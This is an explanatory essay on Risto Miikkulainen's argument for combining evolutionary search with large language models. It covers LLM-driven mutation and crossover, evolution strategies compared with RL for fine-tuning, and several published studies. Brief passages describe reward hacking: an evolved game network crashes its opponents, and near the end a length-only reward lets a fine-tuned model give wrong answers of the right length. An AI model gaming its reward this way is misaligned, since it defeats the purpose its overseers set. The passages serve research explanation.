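# Risto Miikkulainen on combining large language models with evolutionary computation

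## Miikkulainen's argument for joining evolution and language models

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods loosely modelled on biological evolution. A program keeps many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and makes new candidates from the better ones. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Some researchers now combine the two by using an LLM to write candidates for an evolutionary search, while others use evolution to improve the LLM.

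Risto Miikkulainen, who argues for both combinations, is a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and vice president of AI research at the AI lab of Cognizant, a technology services company. In 2002 he and Kenneth Stanley introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that starts from minimal neural networks and evolves both their wiring and their connection strengths. His book *Neuroevolution* (MIT Press, 2026), written with Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang and David Ha, is named for the use of evolutionary computation to design or train neural networks.

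### How evolutionary search works

The book's first chapter, *Introduction*, gives a small worked example using a neural network of fixed shape. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The population starts as 100 random sets of weights. The network runs a task with each set in turn, and how well it performs determines that set's fitness. Selection keeps the best 20 sets and discards the other 80. The 20 survivors become the parents of 80 new sets, and the cycle starts again with a full population of 100.

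Crossover and mutation produce the new sets. Crossover builds a child by taking each value from one parent or another. If one parent begins 0.2, −1.1, 0.7 and another begins 0.9, 0.3, −0.5, a child might begin 0.2, 0.3, −0.5. Both parents already perform fairly well, so some children may combine their strengths. Mutation changes a value at random, say from 0.3 to 0.8, which introduces numbers that no survivor had.

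This cycle needs neither a correct answer to copy nor any knowledge of how a change in one weight affects the score. By contrast, gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, measures the network's error on examples with known answers, computes which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a small step that way. LLMs learn this way because the text supplies the known answer, which is the word that came next. The chapter still describes it as surprising that this training, scaled up a millionfold in data and computing power, produced systems with general knowledge of the world.

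### The case against hill-climbing

In *Evolution of Neural Networks*, a 2026 tutorial at the evolutionary computation conference GECCO, Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues classify much of AI so far as imitation. Gradient descent on labelled data is powerful for prediction tasks such as recognising objects, making diagnoses and forecasting, where past records contain the answers. Agents are systems that act over many steps towards a goal. There is often no record of the right behaviour for them, so it has to be discovered. Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues made the same argument in nearly the same words in *Neuroevolution*, a 2025 talk.

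Reinforcement learning (RL) is the usual tool for that job. It makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, so it doesn't need to be given the correct answers. Miikkulainen objects that RL mostly improves a single solution, exploring close to it and shifting towards whatever earns more reward. If every possible solution is a point on a landscape, with height representing its score, RL climbs the nearest hill well but doesn't reach a higher peak elsewhere. A population of solutions can occupy many hills at once, and crossover can place a child far from both its parents.

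In *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation*, Miikkulainen (2020) argues that three properties of a landscape make the difference matter. His list has changed little since.

The search space may be too large for even many fresh starts to explore most of it. His example is the multiplexer, a circuit that receives a 6-bit address and 64 data bits and must output the data bit at that address. An engineer can write one down directly, but if a search treats it as an unknown logical function of 70 inputs, there are at least 2^(2^70) possibilities. Printed in 10-point type, that number would be 95 light years long. Evolution still found a solution because the space is structured so that partial solutions help.

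The space may also have too many dimensions. Success then requires good values for many variables at once, and a single step improves little. He cites Deb and Myburgh, who evolved near-optimal production schedules for metal casting, with up to a billion variables.

Finally, the search space may be deceptive, with local improvements leading away from the best solutions. This happens with sorting networks, which are arrangements of compare-and-swap operations that put a list of numbers in order, because a smaller network often needs a substantially different structure. Miikkulainen reports that a search that had several objectives and rewarded novelty, or difference from the solutions already in the population, found a new minimal network for 20 inputs.

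These results show that evolution can handle such spaces, but they are weak evidence about RL because none of them compares evolution with RL. The sorting-network search beat other evolutionary methods, and the casting schedules depended on a starting procedure and operators that Deb and Myburgh had tailored to the problem. High dimensionality alone also does not make hill-climbing fail, since gradient descent trains LLMs with billions of parameters. Miikkulainen and colleagues offer one direct comparison, on a control task in which a cart must balance two poles and the controller receives positions but no velocities. NEAT found compact networks that compute how the poles are moving, while standard RL based on value functions (estimates of future reward) failed. The result is real, but the task is small and the comparison long predates current RL.

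He distinguished RL from evolution less sharply in a 2021 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Risto Miikkulainen*. He suggested that RL may be the better choice where every trial has a downside. Evolution suits problems where a model can stand in for the world, trials are easy to run, and the designer wants surprises. This position is much easier to defend than the tutorial's unqualified heading that creativity in RL is limited.

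### What he means by creativity

Miikkulainen uses "creativity" to mean the discovery of working solutions that people had not anticipated. Because this standard applies to results, a machine can meet it without intentions or taste. He traces creativity to variation, which produces individuals very different from the existing ones, and in the same interview he called it "the creativity part" of evolution.

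He illustrated this with learning to walk. An RL agent tends to be cautious, since it does best by staying upright. A population can include individuals that take one step, or jump, and fall flat. Combining a couple of these failures may produce offspring that fall forwards in a controlled way, which turns into running. The failures were stepping stones, and a method that only improved its current gait would probably not have found them.

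Miikkulainen's more practical example is basil. A team searched for lighting recipes that would improve the plant's flavour, using a model trained on a few hundred real growth experiments to score about a million candidates. They had capped the light at 18 hours a day because they assumed the natural daily cycle was a sensible limit. The best recipes all used the full 18 hours. The search could move to 24 hours of light only after the team removed the cap. The flavour improved further, which surprised the biologists.

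This kind of creativity also produces solutions that nobody wanted. Students in one of his classes evolved a network to play five-in-a-row on a very large board. It won the class tournament, mostly by placing moves millions of squares away, which made the opposing programs expand their memory to cover the distance until they crashed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A broad search is as good at finding loopholes as at finding running gaits, so the choice of fitness measure is as important as the search.

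### The XPRIZE strategies

Miikkulainen's favourite large example doesn't use an LLM. In 2020 and 2021 XPRIZE, an organisation that runs prize competitions, held a Pandemic Response Challenge. In it, 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 programs that prescribed schedules of COVID-19 restrictions for 235 countries and regions. The schedules covered 12 kinds of intervention, from school closures to mask rules, and a single region had about 10^620 possible 90-day schedules. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024), which Miikkulainen co-wrote, used the 169 programs as the starting population for evolution.

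The first obstacle was that crossover could not combine the programs directly, because some were epidemiological models and others were sets of decision rules or machine-learning systems. Meyerson and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to mimic each program, using 212,400 examples of what it prescribed. With all 169 strategies in the same form, they ran evolution for 100 generations in ten independent trials. They measured fitness by predicted cases and the stringency of the restrictions, aiming for a Pareto front, a set of strategies in which none can improve on one measure without doing worse on the other.

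The evolved strategies beat the experts' own. They included a strictly better alternative to roughly three quarters of the best trade-offs among the 169 networks. They also beat strategies evolved from random networks. The program recorded ancestry, so Meyerson and colleagues could trace each final strategy back to the submissions it came from. They found that some teams with unimpressive scores had contributed a great deal. A contest that keeps only the winner would lose the good ideas that mediocre strategies can contain.

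All of these scores came from a predictor, a model that forecasts cases under a given schedule. Meyerson and colleagues used the same predictor to guide the evolution and to score the results, so the evolved strategies had a hundred generations to fit its quirks, which may explain part of their margin. They acknowledge that errors in such a model can compound over time, that they treated every kind of restriction as equally burdensome, and that no decision-maker had tried the strategies. Such forecasts do fail. Miikkulainen himself reports that his group's daily pandemic system missed an omicron surge in December 2021.

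Evolution from random starting points was clearly weaker here. In an artificial policy problem that Meyerson and colleagues built, it failed to find the full set of best trade-offs as the number of available interventions grew. RL methods designed for several objectives also failed there, which gives Miikkulainen's claim about RL some direct support. But population search was not enough on its own. It needed good material to recombine, which human experts had supplied in this case.

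### The objection from mathematics

LLMs draw on far more human expertise than 169 programs can hold, and they have begun to produce results that no human had. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reported that on December 2, 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, posted a five-page paper settling that problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a certain kind of infinite space) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper, signed by Claude, proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. An internal model produced the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed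 it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

This meets Miikkulainen's own standard for creativity because it is a solution that works and that experts had failed to find. It is hard to reconcile with his claim in Cognizant's *Introducing Neuroevolution* (2025) that current models, though powerful, "remain confined to the boundaries of their training". He may have meant partly that a model stops improving once its developer releases it, a complaint he makes in the same passage. But as a claim about what such models can discover, it no longer holds.

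It is harder to say whether the result refutes his narrower claim about RL. The finished proof does not show how much of the model's ability came from RL and how much from text, or whether the system followed one line of attack or generated thousands and kept the promising ones. If it did the latter, Miikkulainen could fairly point out that keeping many candidates and selecting among them is half of evolutionary search. But he would need evidence that this particular system worked that way. Otherwise, any success of an RL-trained model could be relabelled as evolution, and his claim would no longer be testable.

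Miikkulainen has a better reply in his own account of hill-climbing. In 2020 he acknowledged that a hill-climber with good initial insight can find good solutions. Training on a large share of human mathematics may provide that insight, starting the model on the slope of a very high hill. If so, the three limits are real but apply mainly where a model starts far from anything useful. Mathematics also suits any search method because a proof checker can easily tell a correct proof from a wrong one, while a pandemic policy or a robot's behaviour in an unfamiliar building is much harder to score. This leaves the more limited claim that on some problems a population will find more varied or better solutions than RL for the same effort. Only direct comparisons on each problem can settle that.

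### Two directions

If a strong starting point matters this much, LLMs look more like a source of starting points for evolution than a competitor to it. Miikkulainen and colleagues divide the work of combining the two into two directions, "Better evolution through LLMs?" and "Better LLMs through evolution?"

In the first direction, the LLM supplies variation. Random mutation suits lists of numbers, but a random change to a computer program or an English sentence usually breaks it. An LLM has been trained on enough code and prose to propose changes that make sense. Tang and Miikkulainen (2026) include language model crossover in their course slides, *Synergies with Generative AI*. In this method, an LLM reads several parent solutions and writes a child. They argue that it works even where a formal crossover operator is hard to define, and so extends evolution to new kinds of problem. Evolution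 scores the proposals, selects the good ones and keeps a variety of them.

In the second direction, evolutionary search improves the LLM. It can optimize the model's prompts and weights, mergers of several models, or the roles of agents in a team. The book's chapter on the subject, also called *Synergies with Generative AI*, gives two reasons to expect a benefit. First, many developers can reach an LLM only through an interface that hides its weights, so they have no gradients to follow, and a prompt is in any case a string of words, which gradient descent can't optimize directly. Second, merging models had been a "black art" that relied on intuition, and evolution can try combinations that people relying on intuition would skip.

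The second direction depends more on his case against RL than the first does. An LLM could be an excellent source of mutations even if RL had no creative limits, because the benefit comes from the knowledge encoded in the model. Researchers can test his claim directly only in the second direction, especially in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), where evolution strategies and RL methods can start from the same LLM and optimize for the same reward.

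## Language models as mutation and crossover operators

Random mutation rarely works on computer programs because a tiny error can stop one from running. Changing one random letter in "total = price * count" will probably produce a variable that doesn't exist and crash the program. Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs, avoids many crashes by swapping whole operations and variables. But the new program usually computes nonsense, because its parts depend on one another. If one line starts measuring in metres, every line that uses the measurement has to change too.

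*Evolution through large models*, an OpenAI paper by Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022), mutated programs with an LLM trained on code edits instead. Programmers store their work as a series of revisions, from which a model can learn what changes people tend to make to a given piece of code. Tang and Miikkulainen illustrate the method with a test in which mutation had to repair a program with several bugs. The success rate of conventional mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs and reached zero at five. If a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of fixing any one bug, its chance of fixing five at once is 1 in 10 billion. The LLM's success rate did not drop until there were five bugs, because the model could make several changes that fitted together.

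### Evolving walking robots with MAP-Elites

Lehman and colleagues then put the edit model inside an evolutionary search. Each candidate was a Python program that built a two-dimensional robot out of joints and muscles. Its fitness was the distance the robot travelled in the Sodarace simulator.

An ordinary search would soon fill its population with variants of the best walker. MAP-Elites prevents this by sorting robots into a grid by height, width and mass, with one robot per cell. In each round, the search takes a program from the grid, the LLM edits it, and the simulator runs the results. A new robot enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it walks further than the robot already there. A tall, light robot therefore never competes with a short, heavy one, and a mediocre walker with an unusual body can survive and may lead to a better one.

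Starting from four simple designs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the original model had never seen Sodarace in training. After further training on edits from the search, the model filled more cells with better robots, and more of its edits ran. No dataset of such robots had existed before, so Lehman and colleagues used the ones from the search to train a new model that designs a walker to suit a given terrain.

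### Language model crossover

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) showed that an ordinary LLM can combine several parents without being specially trained on edits or instructed to combine them. Elliot Meyerson of Cognizant, who also led the XPRIZE study, led this work. Miikkulainen presents this paper in his lectures alongside two others, but he is not an author of any of the three.

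Language model crossover (LMX) relies on the way LLMs continue text. After a list of similar items, the most probable continuation is another item of the same kind. One round works as follows:

1. The program draws a few parents at random from the population and writes them into a prompt, one per line.
2. The LLM continues the list.
3. The program splits the output into lines, treats each line as a child, and discards any that are not valid candidates.
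4. When there are enough children, the program scores them and cuts the combined population back to its original size, favouring the fittest.

Cognizant's *Harnessing Language Models for Smarter Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the goal is a string of eight binary digits with as many 1s as possible. The prompt lists 11101111, 11110111 and 10100111, and the LLM might continue with 11111111 and 10110111. The first child scores 8 and survives, while the second scores 6 and is discarded. The first child combines the strengths of two parents, with the fourth digit of the second and the fifth digit of the first.

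Ordinary crossover can do this too, and more reliably. On a ten-digit version of the task, it found the perfect string in all 20 runs, while LMX found it in 16 of 20. An LLM can be worth using only for candidates that simple operators handle badly, such as formulas, sentences and code.

### The link to estimation-of-distribution algorithms

Meyerson and colleagues compare LMX with estimation-of-distribution algorithms to explain why continuing a list works. These algorithms replace crossover by fitting a probability distribution to the good candidates and drawing new candidates from it. For binary strings, the simplest version counts the digits at each position. If eight of ten good strings begin with 1, each new string begins with 1 with probability 0.8.

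An LLM also produces probabilities, since it computes how likely each possible next digit or word is, given the parents in the prompt. When Meyerson and colleagues compared the two sets of probabilities on six-digit strings, they found that the gap shrank as the number of parents grew. Ideally, the LLM would draw children from the distribution D that maximises

p(D) × p(x₁ | D) × … × p(xₖ | D),

where x₁ to xₖ are the parents. The terms after the first measure how well D accounts for the parents, so they carry what selection has found. The first term, p(D), is how plausible D was before the LLM saw any parents, and this comes from its training data. A digit-counting algorithm has no such knowledge to draw on. An LLM trained on millions of equations can infer from seven of them what an eighth might look like.

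This is an idealisation, and the direct comparison covered only short binary strings. The order of the parents also affects an LLM's output, whereas it would not affect a true distribution. Listing parents from worst to best shifted the children towards higher fitness, as if the model were continuing a trend. Still, the formula shows that anything discovered with LMX has two sources, training and selection.

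### Formulas and sentences

The most demanding test was symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data. Meyerson and colleagues chose a standard problem called "banana", with 5,300 data points and two input variables. It has no known formula, so the LLM could not have memorised the answer. They used GALACTICA, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on scientific papers. They introduced each prompt as a list of ten formulas that approximate the data but included only seven, and the program accepted up to three more from the model's continuation. The search began with 1,000 formulas adapted from existing benchmarks, then kept a population of 50 for 5,000 generations. A run took about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

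The search settled early on a basic shape, an exponential multiplied by a cosine, and then tuned the constants. In one run it seemed to stall, then made further large improvements around generation 3,000. Meyerson and colleagues compared LMX with gplearn, a popular conventional tool, over ten runs. They describe LMX's formulas in one place as fitter and shorter than gplearn's and in another as of comparable quality, so the safest reading is that the two did about equally well. LMX's balance of accuracy and simplicity was also competitive with that of the best published methods, though it used a graphics processor and they did not.

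Giving gplearn the same starting formulas did not improve it, so LMX's performance did not come only from its starting formulas. LMX also did clearly worse with Pythia, a general-purpose LLM of similar size, than with GALACTICA, so its performance depended heavily on what GALACTICA had learned from scientific text.

The sentiment experiment tested whether evolution improved on sampling repeatedly from the same starting point. The LLM had to make three gloomy quotations more positive while changing them as little as possible. One was Homer Simpson's "Kids, you tried your best and you failed miserably", followed by his advice never to try. A separate neural network scored how positive each new sentence was, and MAP-Elites sorted the sentences into 30 cells by their distance in meaning from the original. In the control, the LLM generated the same number of sentences, 2,500, but always from the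 three original quotations. Over ten runs for each quotation, LMX achieved a higher total score across the cells than the control on all three.

However, text could get a very high score from the scoring network without having anything to do with Homer Simpson. Among results far from the original quotation, evolution often produced repetitive flattery, such as "You are the best that ever happened to me!" three times in a row.

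Meyerson and colleagues also evolved Sodarace programs and prompts for an image generator. About 30% of the Sodarace programs from their largest model were valid. The image task was to make pictures as red, green or blue as possible, and LMX beat ordinary crossover by a wide margin. The lead disappeared when they removed the line describing the task from the LLM's prompt, so much of LMX's advantage there came from that description, which ordinary crossover cannot use.

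### Evolution on bare numbers

Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies*, asked whether an LLM could help when the candidates are only numbers. An evolution strategy samples points around a centre and then moves the centre towards the points that scored well. Their method, EvoLLM, imitates this process but has an LLM choose the next centre. Yujin Tang is also Miikkulainen's co-author on the book.

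The program converts each point to whole numbers, because LLMs handle long decimals inconsistently. On a scale from −3 to 3 with 1,000 steps, the point (−0.6, 0.2) becomes 400, 533. The prompt lists earlier points from worst to best with their scores, and ends with a better score than any so far, followed by a blank. The LLM fills the blank with a new point, and the program samples candidates around it, scores them and adds them to the record.

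On four standard test functions with three or five variables, EvoLLM beat random search and simple hill-climbing. On many of the tasks it also beat an established evolution strategy, and with budgets under ten generations it beat every baseline on every task. It could also evolve the weights of tiny neural networks, with 16 to 40 parameters, for two simulated control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. Problems with more weights were harder for it. In their slides, Tang and Miikkulainen say this improves on standard evolution strategies, which is too broad a claim for problems this small.

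Larger LLMs tended to do worse. The smallest versions of PaLM 2 and Llama 2 outperformed the largest, although GPT-4 did about as well as the small models. Meyerson and colleagues found the opposite with LMX, where larger models produced more valid strings and better robots. A plausible explanation is that larger models encode more knowledge of code, which doesn't help with a list of bare integers. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

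### AlphaEvolve and its successors

These three methods now matter mainly as forerunners. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which applies the same loop to larger programs with much stronger models. The LLM receives earlier programs, chosen for quality and variety, and tries to improve them, and an automatic test scores the results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical bounds, including the best known value for an "uncertainty inequality" in mathematical analysis, which it lowered from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

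Later systems try to get more from each LLM call. Meyerson and colleagues had warned that LMX alone does not stop a population from converging too early, and repeated calls with similar parents often return near-duplicates. *TurboEvolve* (2026) addresses this by having the model write several distinct programs in one response. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes a system that evolves control programs, in which increasing the budget from 45 LLM calls to 200 raised the success rate from 40% to 70% and shortened the program from 80 lines to 59.

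That last result may come from evolution improving on earlier attempts or, more simply, from making more attempts. The best of 200 attempts will usually beat the best of 45, even if no attempt builds on another. Only a comparison with plain sampling that uses the same amount of compute can distinguish the two explanations.

### Evolution against simple sampling

Gideoni and colleagues made that comparison. Sebastian Risi, one of the three, is another of Miikkulainen's co-authors on the book, so this challenge comes from within the field. They tested two simple methods. Plain sampling gives the LLM the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then prompts the LLM for another batch using a random selection of those that ran. Sequential sampling resembles LMX without selection by fitness, since a poor program that runs is as likely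 to become a parent as a good one.

The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. In the machine-learning competitions, the comparison was with AIDE, which was designed for such contests. The last two columns give the number of tasks on which the simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system.

| Tasks | Limit for every method | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
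|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds, against ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions, against AIDE | 24 hours each | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hard optimisation problems, against ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs each | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably with a much smaller budget. But AlphaEvolve's results were sometimes much better. On a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402.

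The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. On those problems, the simple methods also used only the strongest Gemini 2.5 model, while ShinkaEvolve mixed in cheaper ones. The results still count against the assumption that elaborate selection explains the success of these systems. Plain sampling did poorly in the machine-learning competitions, which suggests that giving the model earlier programs helps on some tasks. But choosing those programs by fitness added no clear benefit.

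How people set up the problem mattered more. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality so the search covered a larger class of functions. Every method, simple or complex, then improved the bound to 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Hints in the prompt had a similar effect. On a problem of packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, and in one of three without it.

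Selection can also favor the wrong candidates when scores are noisy. In another test, each method designed a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions with several LLM calls. The search methods picked designs that had scored well by luck on a small set of questions, and whose accuracy fell by more than 10% on new ones. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer did better than any of the designs they picked.

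This evidence conflicts with the sentiment experiment, where evolution clearly beat sampling from the starting quotations. The strength of the models may explain the difference. A model with 1.4 billion parameters rarely writes a good answer at the first attempt, so it needs many rounds of selection. A much stronger model may start close to the best possible answer. If so, evolution helps less on any given problem as LLMs improve, and remains useful mainly on problems where a first attempt still falls far short.

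### When the model only selects

In the experiments described so far, the LLM made the changes and selection used a fixed score. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) had the LLM select instead, in a recreation of Picbreeder, a website where people bred images from 2008 until about 2016. Each Picbreeder image came from a small neural network. Users picked the images they liked, and NEAT mutated and recombined the networks behind them to make the next set. There was no target, yet users arrived at recognisable faces, skulls and cars.

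The new version replaced the users with AI agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. In each session an agent saw 100 images from a shared archive and either chose one to develop or started afresh. It then selected parents from sets of 15 images, and published and titled a favourite after 20 generations. All the variation remained random. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated each setting six times.

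They compared the agents' archives with the human one and with one built from random choices. The agents' images matched common objects nearly as well as the human images, and clearly better than the random ones. But they were hardly more varied than the random images. On a measure of how widely the images' captions spread in meaning, the agents scored 0.696, random choice 0.692 and humans 0.730. The agents kept returning to the same parents and produced dozens of near-copies. They also moved in smaller steps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the agents reached a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

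Giving the agents different personalities helped. With 1,000 personality descriptions, their score rose to 0.734, level with humans. That score overstates the agents' performance, because 10–20% of the images in these archives were noisy patterns with no recognisable content. Such patterns scored extremely well on this measure, apparently because the captioning model described them in many different ways. Sakana AI ran the study with New York University and MIT, and its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, concludes that people are still better at recognising a lucky accident and building on it. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

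This supports Miikkulainen's view that variety drives discovery, but it also shows a risk in his proposal. A population protects against getting stuck only if its members differ. When one LLM makes all the choices, its preferences can narrow the search even though the mutations are random. The near-duplicates that *TurboEvolve* tries to avoid suggest that the search also narrows when one LLM writes all the candidates.

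### Training data or selection

None of these experiments measures what share of the novelty comes from training and what share from selection. For LMX there may be no such split, because the two contributions multiply in the formula for the ideal case. Meyerson and colleagues got worse results when they weakened the training contribution by switching to a less suitable LLM, and also when they weakened selection by always sampling from the same three quotations. With stronger models, Gideoni and colleagues found that the search space, the hints in the prompt and the scoring procedure mattered more than the search method, but they did not test how much the models' training contributed. In Picbreeder, selection turned random variation into recognisable images, but the selector was itself a trained model, so selection's contribution also came partly from training data.

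The sentiment control removed selection by fitness, but it also stopped the LLM from building on its own earlier sentences, so either change could explain the loss. An LLM could also still borrow ideas from its training data when a problem has no known answer. No one had published a formula for the "banana" data, but an exponential multiplied by a cosine is a familiar shape in scientific papers. Separating these effects would require running a single LLM with a fixed number of calls, choosing parents by fitness in half of the runs and at random in the other half, and then searching the training data for anything closely similar to what it found.

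## Evolution strategies for fine-tuning a language model

Miikkulainen's most direct evidence against RL comes from *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the last author. The team fine-tuned the same LLMs for the same reward with evolution strategies (ES) and with RL, and reported that ES did better on every model. They released the paper in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026, adding tasks and stronger RL methods. Other groups have since run similar comparisons, and some of their results contradict the paper's.

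### Noise in the weights

RL explores by varying what one model writes. An LLM draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from its probabilities, so it can give many different answers to one question. GRPO, a widely used RL method, samples a group of answers to each question and scores them. It then adjusts the weights so that every token in an above-average answer becomes more probable and every token in a below-average answer becomes less probable. PPO, an older method, usually uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. With either method, a long answer may get only a single score at the end, which doesn't indicate which tokens contributed to it.

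ES varies the model instead. It makes slightly altered copies of the LLM by adding random noise to all the weights. Each copy answers the questions by always choosing the most probable next token, so any difference in score between two copies comes from their weights. ES then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well, without having to credit any particular token. The update is

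θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

θ is the model's weights and N is the number of copies. The noise for copy n, εₙ, has one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the noise. Zₙ is copy n's reward minus the average reward of all the copies, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Σ sums over all N copies, and the learning rate α sets how far the weights move.

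Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 1, with σ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and four copies:

| Noise ε | Weight tested | Reward | Z | Z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.10 | 0.8 | +1.34 | 1.34 |
| −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| +0.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.22 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.2 | −1.34 | 1.34 |

The last column averages 0.78, and multiplying by 0.05 gives a step of 0.039, so the new weight is about 1.039. The poor copies contribute as much as the good ones, because a low score for a smaller weight is also a reason to increase the weight.

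After the update, ES discards the copies and makes new ones around the new weights, so it keeps only one model and all the copies lie close to it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that, before the rewards are rescaled, the average update is the gradient of a smoothed reward, meaning the reward averaged over nearby weights. ES is therefore a hill-climber too, which limits what it can show about Miikkulainen's objection that RL only climbs the nearest hill. If ES beats RL, that is evidence for putting noise in the weights, but not for keeping a varied population or for crossover.

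### Billions of weights and 30 copies

Storing one set of noise for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and storing 30 sets would take 420. Qiu and colleagues instead store only a random seed for each copy, the short number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same noise, so the program can add the noise one layer at a time, score the copy, and then regenerate the noise to subtract it. It regenerates the noise once more for the final update. Beyond the model itself, each process needs memory for only one extra layer. ES also needs no gradients, which take up much of the memory in RL.

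Qiu and colleagues used a surprisingly small population of 30 copies. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights, and researchers had assumed that a search through billions would be hopeless. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few independent directions of change, in which case a handful of random directions could be enough to find an improvement. Ba and colleagues later found that larger LLMs need smaller populations, whereas the old assumption implied that they would need larger ones.

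The number of perturbations needed also depends on the reward. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that one is enough when the reward is cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct text. Training on right-or-wrong scores often needs about 30. A small change in the weights nearly always shifts a probability a little, but it often leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so ES learns nothing from it.

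### The Countdown experiment

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen and Llama families on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. Every method had the same total number of training evaluations. ES used the same settings throughout, while each RL method used the best settings found in a small search for each model.

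The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. For each model, the first RL column gives the highest score among the original RL methods, and the second also includes the methods added in the revision.

| Model | Before training | Best RL, 2025 | Best RL, 2026 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
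| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The first version of the paper gives average gains over the untrained models of 36.4 percentage points for ES, 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The "36%" in Miikkulainen's 2026 GECCO tutorial is the average gain for ES; final accuracy after ES averaged 44%.

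The revision added another implementation of GRPO and a variant called Dr.GRPO. ES still came first on every model, but its average lead over the best RL method fell from 14 points to 7. The change is most striking on the smallest model, which Qiu and colleagues had presented in 2025 as a case where ES could get started and RL could not. Dr.GRPO came within a point of ES on that model, so the original failure came from the particular RL implementations. The revision also omits the first version's claim that ES usually needed less than 20% of RL's training evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

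Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley got a different result with the same ES code. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, they compared ES with GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, using two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown with Llama 1B, it scored 37.6% and ES scored 15.2%. Their ES score is close to the 16.8% in the table above, but their GRPO score is more than twice the best RL result there. They report peak accuracy during training, which raises the scores of both methods, but that can't explain why only GRPO's score was so much higher than in the table. The most likely reason is that the RL methods in the original comparison could have been improved a lot.

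In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) had more success with their own version of ES, EGGROLL. It reached 72.9% on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model, above the 66.8% that ES had reached with Qwen 7B. This confirms that ES can train models of this size well, but it is weak evidence of how ES compares with RL, because the published GRPO results they used for comparison were for a different model.

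The tasks added in the revision have similar limits. ES raised Qwen 3B from 2% to 66.5% on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, but there was no RL run for comparison. In mathematics, Qiu and colleagues compared ES with strong public RL models and used scores on the test problems to choose which saved versions of their own model to report. They say this is standard practice, but it tends to inflate scores.

### Short answers and reward hacking

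A separate experiment trained Qwen 7B to answer briefly. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so the model could hack the reward by giving a wrong answer of the right length. For example, if the correct answer was "Red", "Cat" would have earned the full reward.

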